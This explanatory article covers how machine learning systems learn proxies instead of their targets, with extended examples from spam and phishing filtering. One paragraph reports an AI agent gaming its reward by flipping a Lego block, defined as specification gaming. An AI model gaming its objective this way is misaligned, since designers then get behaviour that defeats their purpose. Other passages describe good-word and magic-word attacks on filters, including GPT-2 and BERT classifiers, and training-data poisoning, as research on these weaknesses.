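# Specification gaming and unintended learned proxies: how machine learning systems learn true but unwanted correlates of a target

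## What does it mean to learn a proxy instead of the target?

Machine learning systems often succeed by relying on something that merely correlates with what their designers care about. The *target* is what the designers want the system to detect or bring about. For a spam filter, it is mail that the recipient does not want. A *proxy* is anything else that stands in for the target, such as a phrase common in unwanted mail. While the proxy and target occur together, the system performs well, and nobody has much reason to check which one it learned. When they don't, the system follows the proxy. Psychologists found the same problem long before computers existed, in a horse called Clever Hans that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unintentional body language.

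### Clever Hans

In Berlin in 1904, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was showing visitors a horse named Hans that answered questions about arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. Strangers got correct answers from the horse when von Osten was away, and in September a commission of thirteen men found no trickery. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the experiments that settled the matter, which Pfungst carried out that autumn with the psychologist Carl Stumpf. He alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. Shown a numeral on a card, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems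 right this way, and 29 of 31 when the two men repeated them knowing the sums.

Tests with large blinders showed that Hans relied on sight. He answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst eventually found that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof after setting a problem, and Hans began to tap. At the correct count, the questioner's head gave a tiny involuntary jerk upward, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. When he asked for three plus four but stayed bent over until the count reached fourteen, Hans tapped fourteen times.

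Von Osten had apparently tried in good faith to teach the horse numbers, using wooden pins, a counting frame, spoken words and a carrot for each right answer. In Pfungst's account, which is reconstruction rather than experiment on this point, the pins and words changed between lessons and only the movement at the end stayed constant. Hans learned to respond to that movement. The public demonstrations could not reveal this because the questioner normally knew the answer, and more demonstrations of the same kind would only have added to the horse's record of correct answers.

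### What a test score measures

Supervised learning, the standard way of training a classifier, has a similar weak point. The designers collect examples, such as emails, and give each a *label*, such as "spam" or "not spam". The model receives each example as a set of *features*, measurable properties like the words in a message or the pixels in a picture, and computes a predicted label from them. A *loss function* measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the average loss small. To check that the model has not just memorised its examples, the designers randomly set some aside before training as a *test set* and score the model on those. Because the split is random, the training and test data come from the same source. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

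In symbols, training looks for a model *f* with a low value of

R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)],

where *x* is an example, *y* its label, ℓ the loss, and E the average over examples drawn from the source. The test set estimates the same R. Now take two rules, one based on the *core feature*, which defines the target, and one based on a *cue* that merely accompanies it. If the cue was present in every example with the target and absent from every other, the two rules give identical answers throughout the training set and throughout the test set. They have the same R, and more test data from the same source will never separate them.

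D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with about the same test performance. Which model it returns can depend on arbitrary details, such as the random seed that sets a model's starting numbers. The researchers varied details like this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The resulting models scored similarly on ordinary test sets but behaved differently on tests designed to probe what they relied on.

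Sometimes using the proxy improves a model's score. Doctors mark the skin with ink around lesions that worry them, and D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on these marks. The doctor's judgement may rest on information missing from the photograph. If so, the ink improves predictions based on the lesion's appearance, and a classifier must use it to get the best possible score on that data. But a classifier meant to help doctors reach a judgement would be used on lesions that no one had marked yet.

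### True correlates and flukes

Some of the correlations a model learns are accidents of a small sample. With enough features and only a few hundred examples, some feature will correlate with the labels by chance, and a model that relies on it will fit the training examples but fail on new ones from the same source. This is *overfitting*, and an ordinary test set exposes it. A *true correlate*, by contrast, is a feature whose association with the target is real in the population that supplied the training data. The association appears in the test set at about the same strength, and a larger dataset only confirms it.

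Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, use the moon to illustrate the difference between a chance correlation and a lasting one. Air quality might vary with the moon's phase in a small sample, but the pattern would disappear in a new sample. Tidal range varies with the brightness of the night, and this pattern lasts because the moon's phase drives both, even though neither causes the other. A model that predicted tides from the light at night might do reasonably well, but it would fail once somebody put up floodlights.

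Statisticians would call the link between tides and moonlight *spurious*, meaning that neither causes the other. Machine learning researchers use the word more loosely, for a correlation on which a model should not rely. When Bell and Wang read a first set of 65 papers on the subject, they found very few that appealed to causation. Researchers instead object to a correlation on one of four grounds: it is irrelevant to the task, it does not carry over to new data, no human would use it, or using it does harm. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use the second ground in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, calling these correlations spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. A correlation can be objectionable on one ground but not another. For example, an applicant's gender might predict past hiring decisions at every firm in a country, and so carry over to new data,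 but no employer should use it.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the data indicated that the designers wanted the network to use shape.

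Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in nested sets. The largest set contains every possible rule. The next contains the rules that fit the training data, and the one inside that contains the rules that also pass a test on data from the same source. The innermost contains the intended solution, which still works on data of a different kind. The table shows a rule that fails at each stage and the one that remains.

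| Rule for telling stars from moons | Training pictures | New pictures, same source | Pictures with the shapes moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white (not a solution) | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorise each training picture (overfitting) | works | fails | fails |
| Go by location (shortcut) | works | works | fails |
| Go by shape (intended solution) | works | works | works |

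Moving the shapes is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. The last column of the table is the only one that involves such a shift and the only one that distinguishes the shortcut from the intended solution.

Several groups of researchers had been studying this failure under separate names. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey by Steinmann and colleagues, explains how the terms relate, using the example of a classifier that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. A *spurious correlation* is a correlation in the data between the label and any feature the designers consider irrelevant, which here means anything other than the bird's characteristics. A model takes a *shortcut* when it bases its decisions on such a correlation, and "Clever Hans behaviour" is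 another name for this. A *confounder*, strictly, is a common cause. A bird's build and abilities influence where it lives and also determine its class, so the background of the photograph is correlated with the label. Many machine learning papers use "confounder" for the cue itself, which the survey advises against.

On this account, whether a feature is relevant depends on the task. If the designers wanted to classify habitats, the water would be the core feature and the bird would be the cue.

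Steinmann and colleagues also separate spurious correlations by origin. Waterbirds spend more time on water than other birds do, so the correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds is *world-induced*. If one photographer had supplied all the waterbird pictures and signed them, the correlation between signature and label would be *sampling-induced*, because it would come from how the data was gathered. Both correlations would hold in test pictures held back from the same collection, so both behave as true correlates there. Collecting new data more carefully would remove the correlation with the signature, but a faithful sample of waterbirds would still include water in the pictures.

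The damage a shortcut does can be hard to see in average accuracy. Suppose 95 of every 100 photographs show a bird against its usual background. A rule that classifies by background alone scores 95% but gets the other five wrong. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), a theoretical study of how small networks pick up such cues, describes how a model can be accurate on average but no better than guessing where the correlation is absent or reversed. Researchers therefore often report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup the model handles worst.

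Attempts at a stricter definition have not converged. Ye and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. The Steinmann survey objects that a correlation can be perfect and still spurious, and the stars and moons seem to bear this out, since location predicted the label there without exception. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part and sets two conditions. In training, the spurious part must carry information about the label beyond what the core part already gives; in use, it must carry none. Written out, with ⊥ for statistical independence:

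- in training, *z*<sub>spurious</sub> and *y* are not independent given *z*<sub>core</sub>
- in use, *z*<sub>spurious</sub> ⊥ *y* given *z*<sub>core</sub>

That fits the surgical ink well, but it does not fit the stars and moons, where the network used location even though shape alone determined every label. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) states that the field still lacks a unified formal definition. The behavioural definition, good performance on data from the same source as the training data and poor performance after a shift, covers both cases.

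### Where a proxy can enter

Designers can convey the target to a system only indirectly, through a *specification* (the labels, loss or reward). Training turns this specification into a rule. A proxy can enter through the label, the learned rule, or the score that the system optimises.

Labels record what people were able to write down, which may differ from the target. Amazon wanted a tool that would identify strong job candidates from their résumés, but the tool learned from earlier human decisions. Even a model that reproduced those decisions perfectly would have missed the target. Geirhos and colleagues recount that the tool came to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

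A system can also learn a proxy when every label is correct. The stars and moons were all labelled correctly. Von Osten also rewarded his horse with carrots for correct answers, but the horse still learned to watch his head. To explain why training so often settles on the cue when the core feature was also there to learn, we need to look at the learning process as well as the data.

The score matters most for systems that act. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm whose designers wanted it to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the red block upside down instead. In other systems,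 the score comes from a *reward model* trained on human or AI judgements, so a proxy learned by one model can become the objective of another.

*Specification gaming* is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Shah, Varma and colleagues define *goal misgeneralization*, in their 2022 paper of that name, as a system competently pursuing an unintended goal in new situations despite having received correct feedback in training. It can take some work to tell which of the two has occurred in a given case.

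## How does a spam filter learn to block honest mail?

A message is spam because somebody sent it in bulk to people who had not asked for it. *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000), an early test of a learned filter, notes that because this definition doesn't depend on content, it might seem surprising that filtering by content works at all. The text doesn't show how a message was sent, so a filter that reads only the text can only learn cues that correlate with spam. These cues work because spam has a recognisable style and covers topics that seldom come up in honest mail, and they keep working for as long as spammers and honest senders write differently.

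### Graham's filter

In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham explains how he built a filter out of such cues. He had first spent about six months writing rules by hand. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of his honest mail, but the last few percent of the spam were hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more honest messages. The filter that replaced his rules relies on counting:

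1. The program starts with two collections of about 4,000 messages each, one of spam and one of honest mail. It splits every message, including the headers and the hidden formatting code, into *tokens*, which are mostly words.
2. For each token, it counts the occurrences in spam (*b*) and in honest mail (*g*). With *N* for the number of messages in a collection, the token's spam probability is *p* = (*b*/*N*<sub>spam</sub>) / (*b*/*N*<sub>spam</sub> + 2*g*/*N*<sub>honest</sub>). The program keeps *p* between 0.01 and 0.99 and ignores very rare tokens.
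3. When a new message arrives, the program picks out the fifteen tokens whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5. A token it has never met gets 0.4.
4. It combines the fifteen: *P* = *p*<sub>1</sub>⋯*p*<sub>15</sub> / (*p*<sub>1</sub>⋯*p*<sub>15</sub> + (1−*p*<sub>1</sub>)⋯(1−*p*<sub>15</sub>)).
5. If *P* is above 0.9, it treats the message as spam.

The 2 in the second step is a deliberate bias. Graham counted each occurrence in honest mail twice because losing a real message is much worse than seeing an unwanted one. The formula in the fourth step is Bayes' rule with two simplifying assumptions, which Graham (2003) stated in *Better Bayesian Filtering*. They are that tokens occur independently within each kind of mail, and that a new message is as likely to be spam as not before the filter looks at its tokens. Graham assumed equal chances because the share of spam in his mail changed from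 hour to hour. In his collection, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99, so a message with both and no other evidence would score 0.9997.

The filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and at first blocked no honest mail. It also used cues that Graham had not thought of. The token "ff0000", the code for bright red text, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. "Lisp", the name of a programming language, appeared in much of his honest mail and none of his spam, so including it helped a message get past the filter. Neither token has anything to do with whether he had asked for a message. Graham wrote about programming languages and had a friend called Morris, so one spam got through because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and "morris".

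### When honest senders start using red

A small calculation shows how a cue like red text can turn against honest mail. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose that 40% of a person's spam contains red text and only 0.4% of their honest mail does. Red text is then 100 times as common in spam, which gives it a *likelihood ratio* of 100. With equal chances at the start, the odds that a message is spam are the product of the ratios for everything in it. An honest message now arrives in red, and its other words, taken together, are ten times as common in honest mail as in spam:

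odds = 100 × 1/10 = 10, so probability = 10/11 ≈ 0.909

The filter blocks it. But 0.909 is the right score for the old mail, where ten out of every eleven messages like this one were spam. A filter that ignored the colour would have made more mistakes on that mail, as it would if it ignored any other informative cue.

Then honest senders take up red, perhaps because a popular mail program starts to offer it, and 30% of honest mail contains it. The likelihood ratio drops to 40/30, or about 1.33:

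odds = 1.33 × 1/10 ≈ 0.133, so probability ≈ 0.12

About 88% of messages like this one are now honest, but the filter still gives them a spam probability of 0.909 because its counts come from the old mail. Spam has not changed, and nobody has attacked the filter. Red messages have gone from 4 in every 1,000 honest ones to 300, so a mistake that was once rare could now affect a large part of the person's mail. Graham's double counting would help a little by halving the original ratio to 50, which would lower this message's score to 0.83 and let it through. But a message whose other words were only five times as common in honest mail would still score 0.909.

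Something similar happened to Graham within months. In the month to 10 January 2003, his filter blocked three honest messages. Two were newsletters from companies he had bought things from. Both companies had just switched to commercial bulk senders, which made the headers and text look much more like spam. Graham had never asked for the newsletters, but he counted them as honest because he had not been deleting them as spam, so even the label was something of a proxy. The third message came from Egypt and was all in capitals, which made it look to the filter like a Nigerian scam letter. By then the filter had blocked five of about 7,740 honest messages in total, or 0.06%, but Graham did not trust this figure because the sample was so small.

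### The SpamAssassin date rule

On 1 January 2010, SpamAssassin, a much more widely used open-source filter, made this kind of mistake everywhere at once. People write its rules, each of which tests for one property, and an optimiser sets how many points each rule is worth. By default, a message needs 5.0 points to count as spam. One of the rules, FH_DATE_PAST_20XX, matched any year from 2010 to 2099 in a message's date line. Its description, "The date is grossly in the future", was accurate when it was written.

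The optimiser was a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of weights and repeatedly recombines and alters the best ones. It gave the date rule 3.5 points, according to the SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason in *SAY2K10 Doh* (2010). A high weight for future dates made sense. In a January 2010 test recorded in Apache SpamAssassin's *revamp DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX rules*, a date in the distant future appeared in about 0.24% of spam and 0.0004% of honest mail, a likelihood ratio of roughly 600, which is well above the ratio for red text in the invented example.

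A comment on a bug report warned the developers 14 months ahead that the rule would start to hit legitimate mail. The report, Apache SpamAssassin's *DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX overlaps with FH_DATE_PAST_20XX*, began as a complaint that this rule and a better one were both adding points for the same fault. Grepular's *SpamAssassin 2010 Bug* (2010) dates the warning to 5 November 2008 and the fix to 30 June 2009. The fix moved the first matching year to 2020, but Mason made it only in the development version and forgot to copy it to the 3.2 series, the stable release that people were running.

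When the new year came, almost every message started with about 3.5 points and needed only 1.5 more to count as spam. According to Mason, SpamAssassin wrongly flagged 2% of honest mail in the first 13 hours. The rest got through because other rules added few points. The project released corrected rules at about 19:00 UTC that day (O'Shea, 2010, *Apache SpamAssassin Y2K10 Rule Bug*). The project's record of the incident, *FH_DATE_PAST_20XX scores on all mails dated 2010 or later* (2010), describes an administrator who had installed the new rules by 9 January but was still losing legitimate mail because he had been restarting the wrong program.

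Much of this was human error. Somebody wrote a fixed year into a rule meant to detect future dates, and somebody else forgot to ship the repair. But the optimiser had learned the rule's weight of 3.5 from data. In all the mail that existed before 2010, "dated 2010 or later" and "dated in the future" picked out the same messages, so the optimiser had no basis for treating the rule as risky. With a weight of 0.5, the same two errors would have done little harm. Mason thought the optimiser should not give so many points to a simple rule unless a person had checked it first. For the long term, the developers preferred to compare a message's date with the time it was received, a test that does not expire.

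### Test collections that mislead

Tests on public collections of mail can hide this weakness. People do not want to publish their mailboxes, so researchers often take honest mail from one place and spam from another, and any difference between the two sources then helps a filter separate spam from honest mail. Androutsopoulos and colleagues built a well-known collection, Ling-Spam, from 2,412 messages sent to a mailing list for linguists and 481 spam messages that one of them had received. They acknowledged that the honest messages were more specialised than most people's mail. A filter can therefore do well on Ling-Spam by recognising messages about linguistics.

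Schneider, in *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Anti-Spam E-Mail Filtering* (2003), tried the same methods on Ling-Spam and on PU1, a collection based on a real mailbox. The best version misclassified 1.1% of Ling-Spam and 2.6% of PU1. Schneider mentions Ling-Spam's specific vocabulary and concludes that PU1 seems harder. The proportion of spam may also matter, since spam makes up 17% of Ling-Spam and 44% of PU1, and a filter that passed everything would be right on 83% of Ling-Spam. Headers can also reveal a message's source. Hovold warned in *Naive Bayes Spam Filtering Using Word-Position-Based Attributes* (2005) that results on one public collection might be too optimistic if some of the spam in it had gone to an address that received none of the honest mail.

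Many later studies take their honest mail from Enron, the Houston energy company whose internal email became public after its collapse. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* introduced six datasets that combine mail from particular Enron employees with fresh spam. These datasets were more realistic than earlier collections because they kept the messages in chronological order, but the honest mail and the spam still came from different sources.

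A recent detector of phishing, which is mail that tries to trick people into giving up passwords or money, shows this effect. In *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP* (2026), Chakravorty, Price and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on part of a pool of 53,973 emails, and it classified 95.41% of the rest correctly. The classifier gives each word a weight, which is negative if the word indicates honest mail. The strongest signs of honest mail in the paper's table were "enron" (−5.42) and "vince" (−4.87), and "Houston" (−3.41) counted for more than "meeting" (−3.12). These words also helped on the test emails, which came from the same pool. Honest mail at any other company would lack them, so it would have less to offset any suspicious words it contained. The researchers recognised the problem and recommended filtering out such vocabulary.

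Even tests designed to measure change over time can have this gap. *AURA* (2026) reports a phishing detector's F1 scores, which combine the share of phishing it catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The detector scored 0.986 on mail like its training data. On two newer collections, covering 2015 to 2025, its score fell modestly, to 0.950 and 0.944 overall, and its lowest yearly scores, about 0.92, were for 2025. But the honest mail in both collections was still Enron's, so the test shows how the detector handles new phishing and gives very little evidence of how it would treat honest mail written in 2025.

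### Spammers who add good words

Spammers also break correlations on purpose. If a filter has learned that certain words indicate honest mail, a spammer can paste them into an advertisement. Lowd and Meek measured how well this works in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, related to Graham's, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which sets all its word weights together to predict the labels as well as possible. They counted how many added words it would take to get half of the blocked spam through.

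Adding random dictionary words to spam made it more likely to be blocked, probably because so much spam already contained them. Words that were common in news articles or ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best list of such words, 112 were enough to get spam past the naive Bayes filter and 149 were enough for the maximum entropy filter. A spammer who could send test messages needed far fewer. The spammer finds a message that the filter only just blocks, adds one word at a time, and notes which words get it through. After about 62,000 test messages, 29 words were enough for the naive Bayes filter, and after about 69,000, nine were enough for the maximum entropy filter.

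Before the attack, the maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes, missing 31% less spam. But it was also easier to fool with test messages, because it put very large weights on some words. When Lowd and Meek retrained it to keep the weights smaller, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

Filters built on language models have the same weakness, at least when the models are small and old. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, trained filters based on GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models. They found "magic words" by attacking a simpler filter, then added these words to spam, sometimes within whole sentences. The language models were vulnerable to this and to a change of dataset, such as training on Ling-Spam and testing on Enron mail.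 However, the filters processed at most 32 tokens of each message, so words added at the top would have pushed much of the actual spam past that limit. A filter that processed the whole message might do better.

### Does retraining solve the problem?

Graham expected spam to change and argued that a filter like his would change with it. If spammers misspell a word to disguise it, the misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence than the word itself, because honest senders never use it. He wanted everyone to have a filter trained on their own mail, with separate delete buttons for ordinary mail and spam to keep the counts up to date. Spammers would then find it harder to test their messages, since getting past one person's filter would not guarantee getting past another's.

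This corrects a mistake more slowly when the new mail has more old mail to outweigh. In the red text example, each collection has 4,000 messages, and 16 of the honest ones contain red text. Suppose that the filter keeps all its old mail and that 30% of new honest mail contains red text. The message that scored 0.909 was barely over the threshold, so messages like it would pass once the filter had counted two more honest messages with red text. A message with red text whose other words are neutral should now score 0.57, but the filter would keep blocking it until about 630 new honest messages had arrived, about 190 of them with red text. Giving extra weight to recent mail would shorten the wait.

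This calculation also assumes that every honest message ends up with the right label. But a blocked message goes to the spam folder, where somebody has to find it to correct its label. Graham observed that the better a filter gets, the more likely its user is to ignore everything it catches. Red messages from regular correspondents would mostly get through because of their familiar words, and would slowly reduce the weight on red. Until that weight fell far enough, the filter could still block red messages from strangers writing for the first time.

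Retraining does not help against a change that happens overnight. Rerunning SpamAssassin's optimiser on 31 December 2009 would not have exposed the fault in the date rule, because there was no honest mail from 2010 to train on.

*Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) gives figures for slower changes. The study tested phishing detection on web addresses, not the text of emails, using about 10,000 addresses from each of several periods. The table shows the results for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each cell gives the share of phishing addresses it caught, then the share of harmless addresses it wrongly flagged.

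| Trained on | Tested on same year | Tested on 2019 | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 86.3% / 10.8% | 56.2% / 21.4% | 65.9% / 33.4% | 56.9% / 19.3% |
| 2019 | 83.1% / 14.2% | – | 75.9% / 21.5% | 68.1% / 19.7% |
| 2021 | 78.4% / 16.9% | – | – | 68.9% / 19.7% |

By 2021, the model trained on 2016 data flagged a third of harmless addresses, twice as many as a model trained on 2021 data. But the old model caught phishing from 2021 better than phishing from 2019, which steady change over time would not explain. Some of the decline may be due to differences between the several repositories that supplied the data.

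Some systems need retraining far more often than every few years. *MANTIS* (2025) describes a detector of malicious web domains that its operators retrain every day. Without retraining, its precision (the share of its alarms that were right) had noticeably declined after 14 days.

Retraining a filter becomes a race when spammers adapt. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, adding good words chosen with the help of test messages got more than 99% of previously blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter. After retraining on spam that contained the added words, the filter blocked about as much as before the attack. The test favoured retraining, because the training and test spam drew on the same word lists. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed, and hoped, that filters could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

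This defence can cause a filter to block honest mail, since honest senders use the good words too. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) discusses tests in which a filter blocked more honest mail after spam padded with common words was added to its training data. An attacker can also cause this deliberately. Blaine Nelson and co-workers found that a dictionary attack, which fills training messages with ordinary words, could make the SpamBayes filter unusable when the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages. A better-informed attack on one particular honest email kept it out of the victim's inbox 90% of the time.

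## Why does training settle on the proxy?

A spam filter that treats red text as evidence of spam works well until legitimate senders start using red text. The cue makes its predictions more accurate, so any good learning method would use it. But neural networks also rely on such cues when the core feature alone would get every training example right. Researchers have studied how training adjusts a network's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) to explain this, but they still disagree about why it happens.

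### When the cue improves predictions

Suppose a label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature *x* is a noisy measurement of the label, drawn from a normal distribution with mean *y* and variance 1. The cue *a* is also +1 or −1. It equals *y* in 95% of cases, and its errors are unrelated to the noise in *x*. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that *y* = +1 as a sum of two terms:

- the core feature contributes ln[e<sup>−(x−1)²/2</sup> / e<sup>−(x+1)²/2</sup>] = 2*x*
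- the cue contributes *a* ln(0.95/0.05) = *a* ln 19, or about ±2.94

The most accurate rule therefore predicts +1 whenever 2*x* + *a* ln 19 is positive. The cue counts for as much as a core value of 1.47, but the core value averages only 1 when the label is +1, so a wrong cue usually outweighs it. If *y* is +1 and *a* is −1, the rule is right only when *x* is above 1.47, which happens 31.8% of the time. When the cue matches the label, the rule is right 99.3% of the time. Overall training accuracy is 0.95 × 99.3% + 0.05 × 31.8% = 96.0%.

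| How often the cue matches the label | Accuracy of the best rule from training | Accuracy of the core feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 96.0% | 84.1% |
| 77.5% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 50% (the cue is uninformative) | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 35.2% | 84.1% |

Neither more data of the same kind nor a better learning algorithm would lead to a different rule. The rule is worth using as long as the cue stays right more than about 77.5% of the time, so whether it is a mistake depends on how reliable the cue is after training.

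The rule relies more on the cue when the core feature is noisier. If *x* had a mean of 3*y* instead of *y*, the log-odds would be 6*x* + *a* ln 19, and the best rule would be right 99.4% of the time even when the cue was wrong. If the core feature had no noise, the cue would add no information.

### Features that people cannot see

A useful cue may be something no person would notice. An *adversarial example* is an input, such as a photograph, that someone has altered so slightly that people can't see the change, but a network misclassifies it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the alterations change patterns that predict the label, whereas many researchers had treated the errors as flukes. They call a feature *f* useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[*y* *f*(*x*)] is above zero. A useful feature is *non-robust*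 if the correlation disappears or reverses when an adversary makes the worst possible small change to each input.

To test whether such features exist in ordinary photographs, they built a training set that contained almost nothing else:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. For each training picture, such as a dog, they picked a class at random, such as cat, and altered the pixels very slightly until the network classified the picture as a cat.
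3. They labelled the altered picture "cat". To a person it still showed a dog, so the new training set looked mislabelled.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for random guessing. On a version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the network trained on relabelled photographs scored 87.9% and the normally trained one scored 96.6%. Since the researchers had chosen the classes at random, the visible dog in a photograph was almost useless for predicting the label "cat". The network must have learned patterns in the alterations that also occur in real photographs of cats.

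In a harder version, every class had a fixed replacement label, so that all the dogs, say, were labeled as cats. The visible shapes now predicted the training labels perfectly but predicted the wrong ones on the test set. The new network still got 43.7% on CIFAR-10, so it had learned a good deal from the invisible patterns even with an obvious alternative available.

Later papers dispute what these patterns are and how much they explain. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in the way that natural features are. If they were, it argues, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial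 examples that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had also allowed for other causes of adversarial examples, but their experiment establishes that invisible predictive features exist and that networks learn them. Standard training does not discourage this, because the loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the label.

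### When many rules fit equally well

In the two-feature model, one rule is best, so two well-trained models should make the same mistakes. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and contrast it with underspecification, where many rules do equally well on data like the training data. They illustrate underspecification with an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is how long people stay infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 a day and *D* is ten days, and also if β is 0.4 a day and *D* is five days. These two epidemics look the same in early case counts, but forecasts that fit those counts equally well can differ by orders of magnitude at the peak.

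Networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary ImageNet test pictures, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

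The random seed also affected how much models relied on associations between gender and profession. The researchers trained 100 versions of the language model BERT, with different random seeds, to judge how similar two sentences were. To measure each version's gender associations, they had it compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man or a woman. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the versions scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test.

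Underspecification explains how a network can learn a shortcut when a better rule was available, but not why training would favour the shortcut. If the choice were arbitrary, networks should learn the core feature about as often as the cue.

### How an easy feature gets ahead

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, already has a preference. It computes a score *s* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> and gives the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−*ys*</sup>). Training starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly changes each one in the direction that lowers the loss, a procedure called gradient descent. For the usual loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, each step changes a weight by

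Δ*w*<sub>j</sub> = η E[*y* *x*<sub>j</sub> *q*],

where η sets the size of the step and *q* is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. At the start, *q* is 1/2 for every example, so the first step is (η/2) E[*y* *x*<sub>j</sub>]. If a feature takes the values +*k* and −*k* and its sign matches the label in a share *p* of cases, this comes to (η/2) *k*(2*p* − 1). A weight grows faster if its feature is larger or more reliable.

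Now suppose the core feature is ±1, the cue is ±10, and both always match the label. After one step, the cue's weight is ten times as large as the core feature's. The cue's contribution to the score (its weight times its value) is 100 times as large. Both ratios stay the same throughout training because the same *q* multiplies both updates.

By the time the model gives the correct label a probability of 99%, *q* has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, and both weights are growing at a fiftieth of their original speed. From the core feature alone, the model would give the correct label a probability of only 51%. If the data had contained no cue, gradient descent would have reached 99% using the core feature alone, but it would have needed about a hundred times as many small steps.

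Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect *gradient starvation*. They considered a class in which every example has one feature and only a fraction λ also has another, with both features absent from the other class. Either feature identifies the class with certainty. But if training stops when the network is 1 − δ confident on every example in the class, its confidence in an example with only the rarer feature is at most

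1 / (1 + ((1 − δ)/δ)<sup>−λ</sup>).

When a tenth of the examples have the rarer feature and training continues to 99.99% confidence, this limit is 72%.

The proof makes strong assumptions about the data and the starting weights, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues also ran an experiment with photographs. They brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture, then trained a standard deep network to tell them apart. It got 100% of new altered pictures right but only 43.2% of unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. The training pictures still showed ears, whiskers and body shapes, but the network could already separate dogs from cats by brightness.

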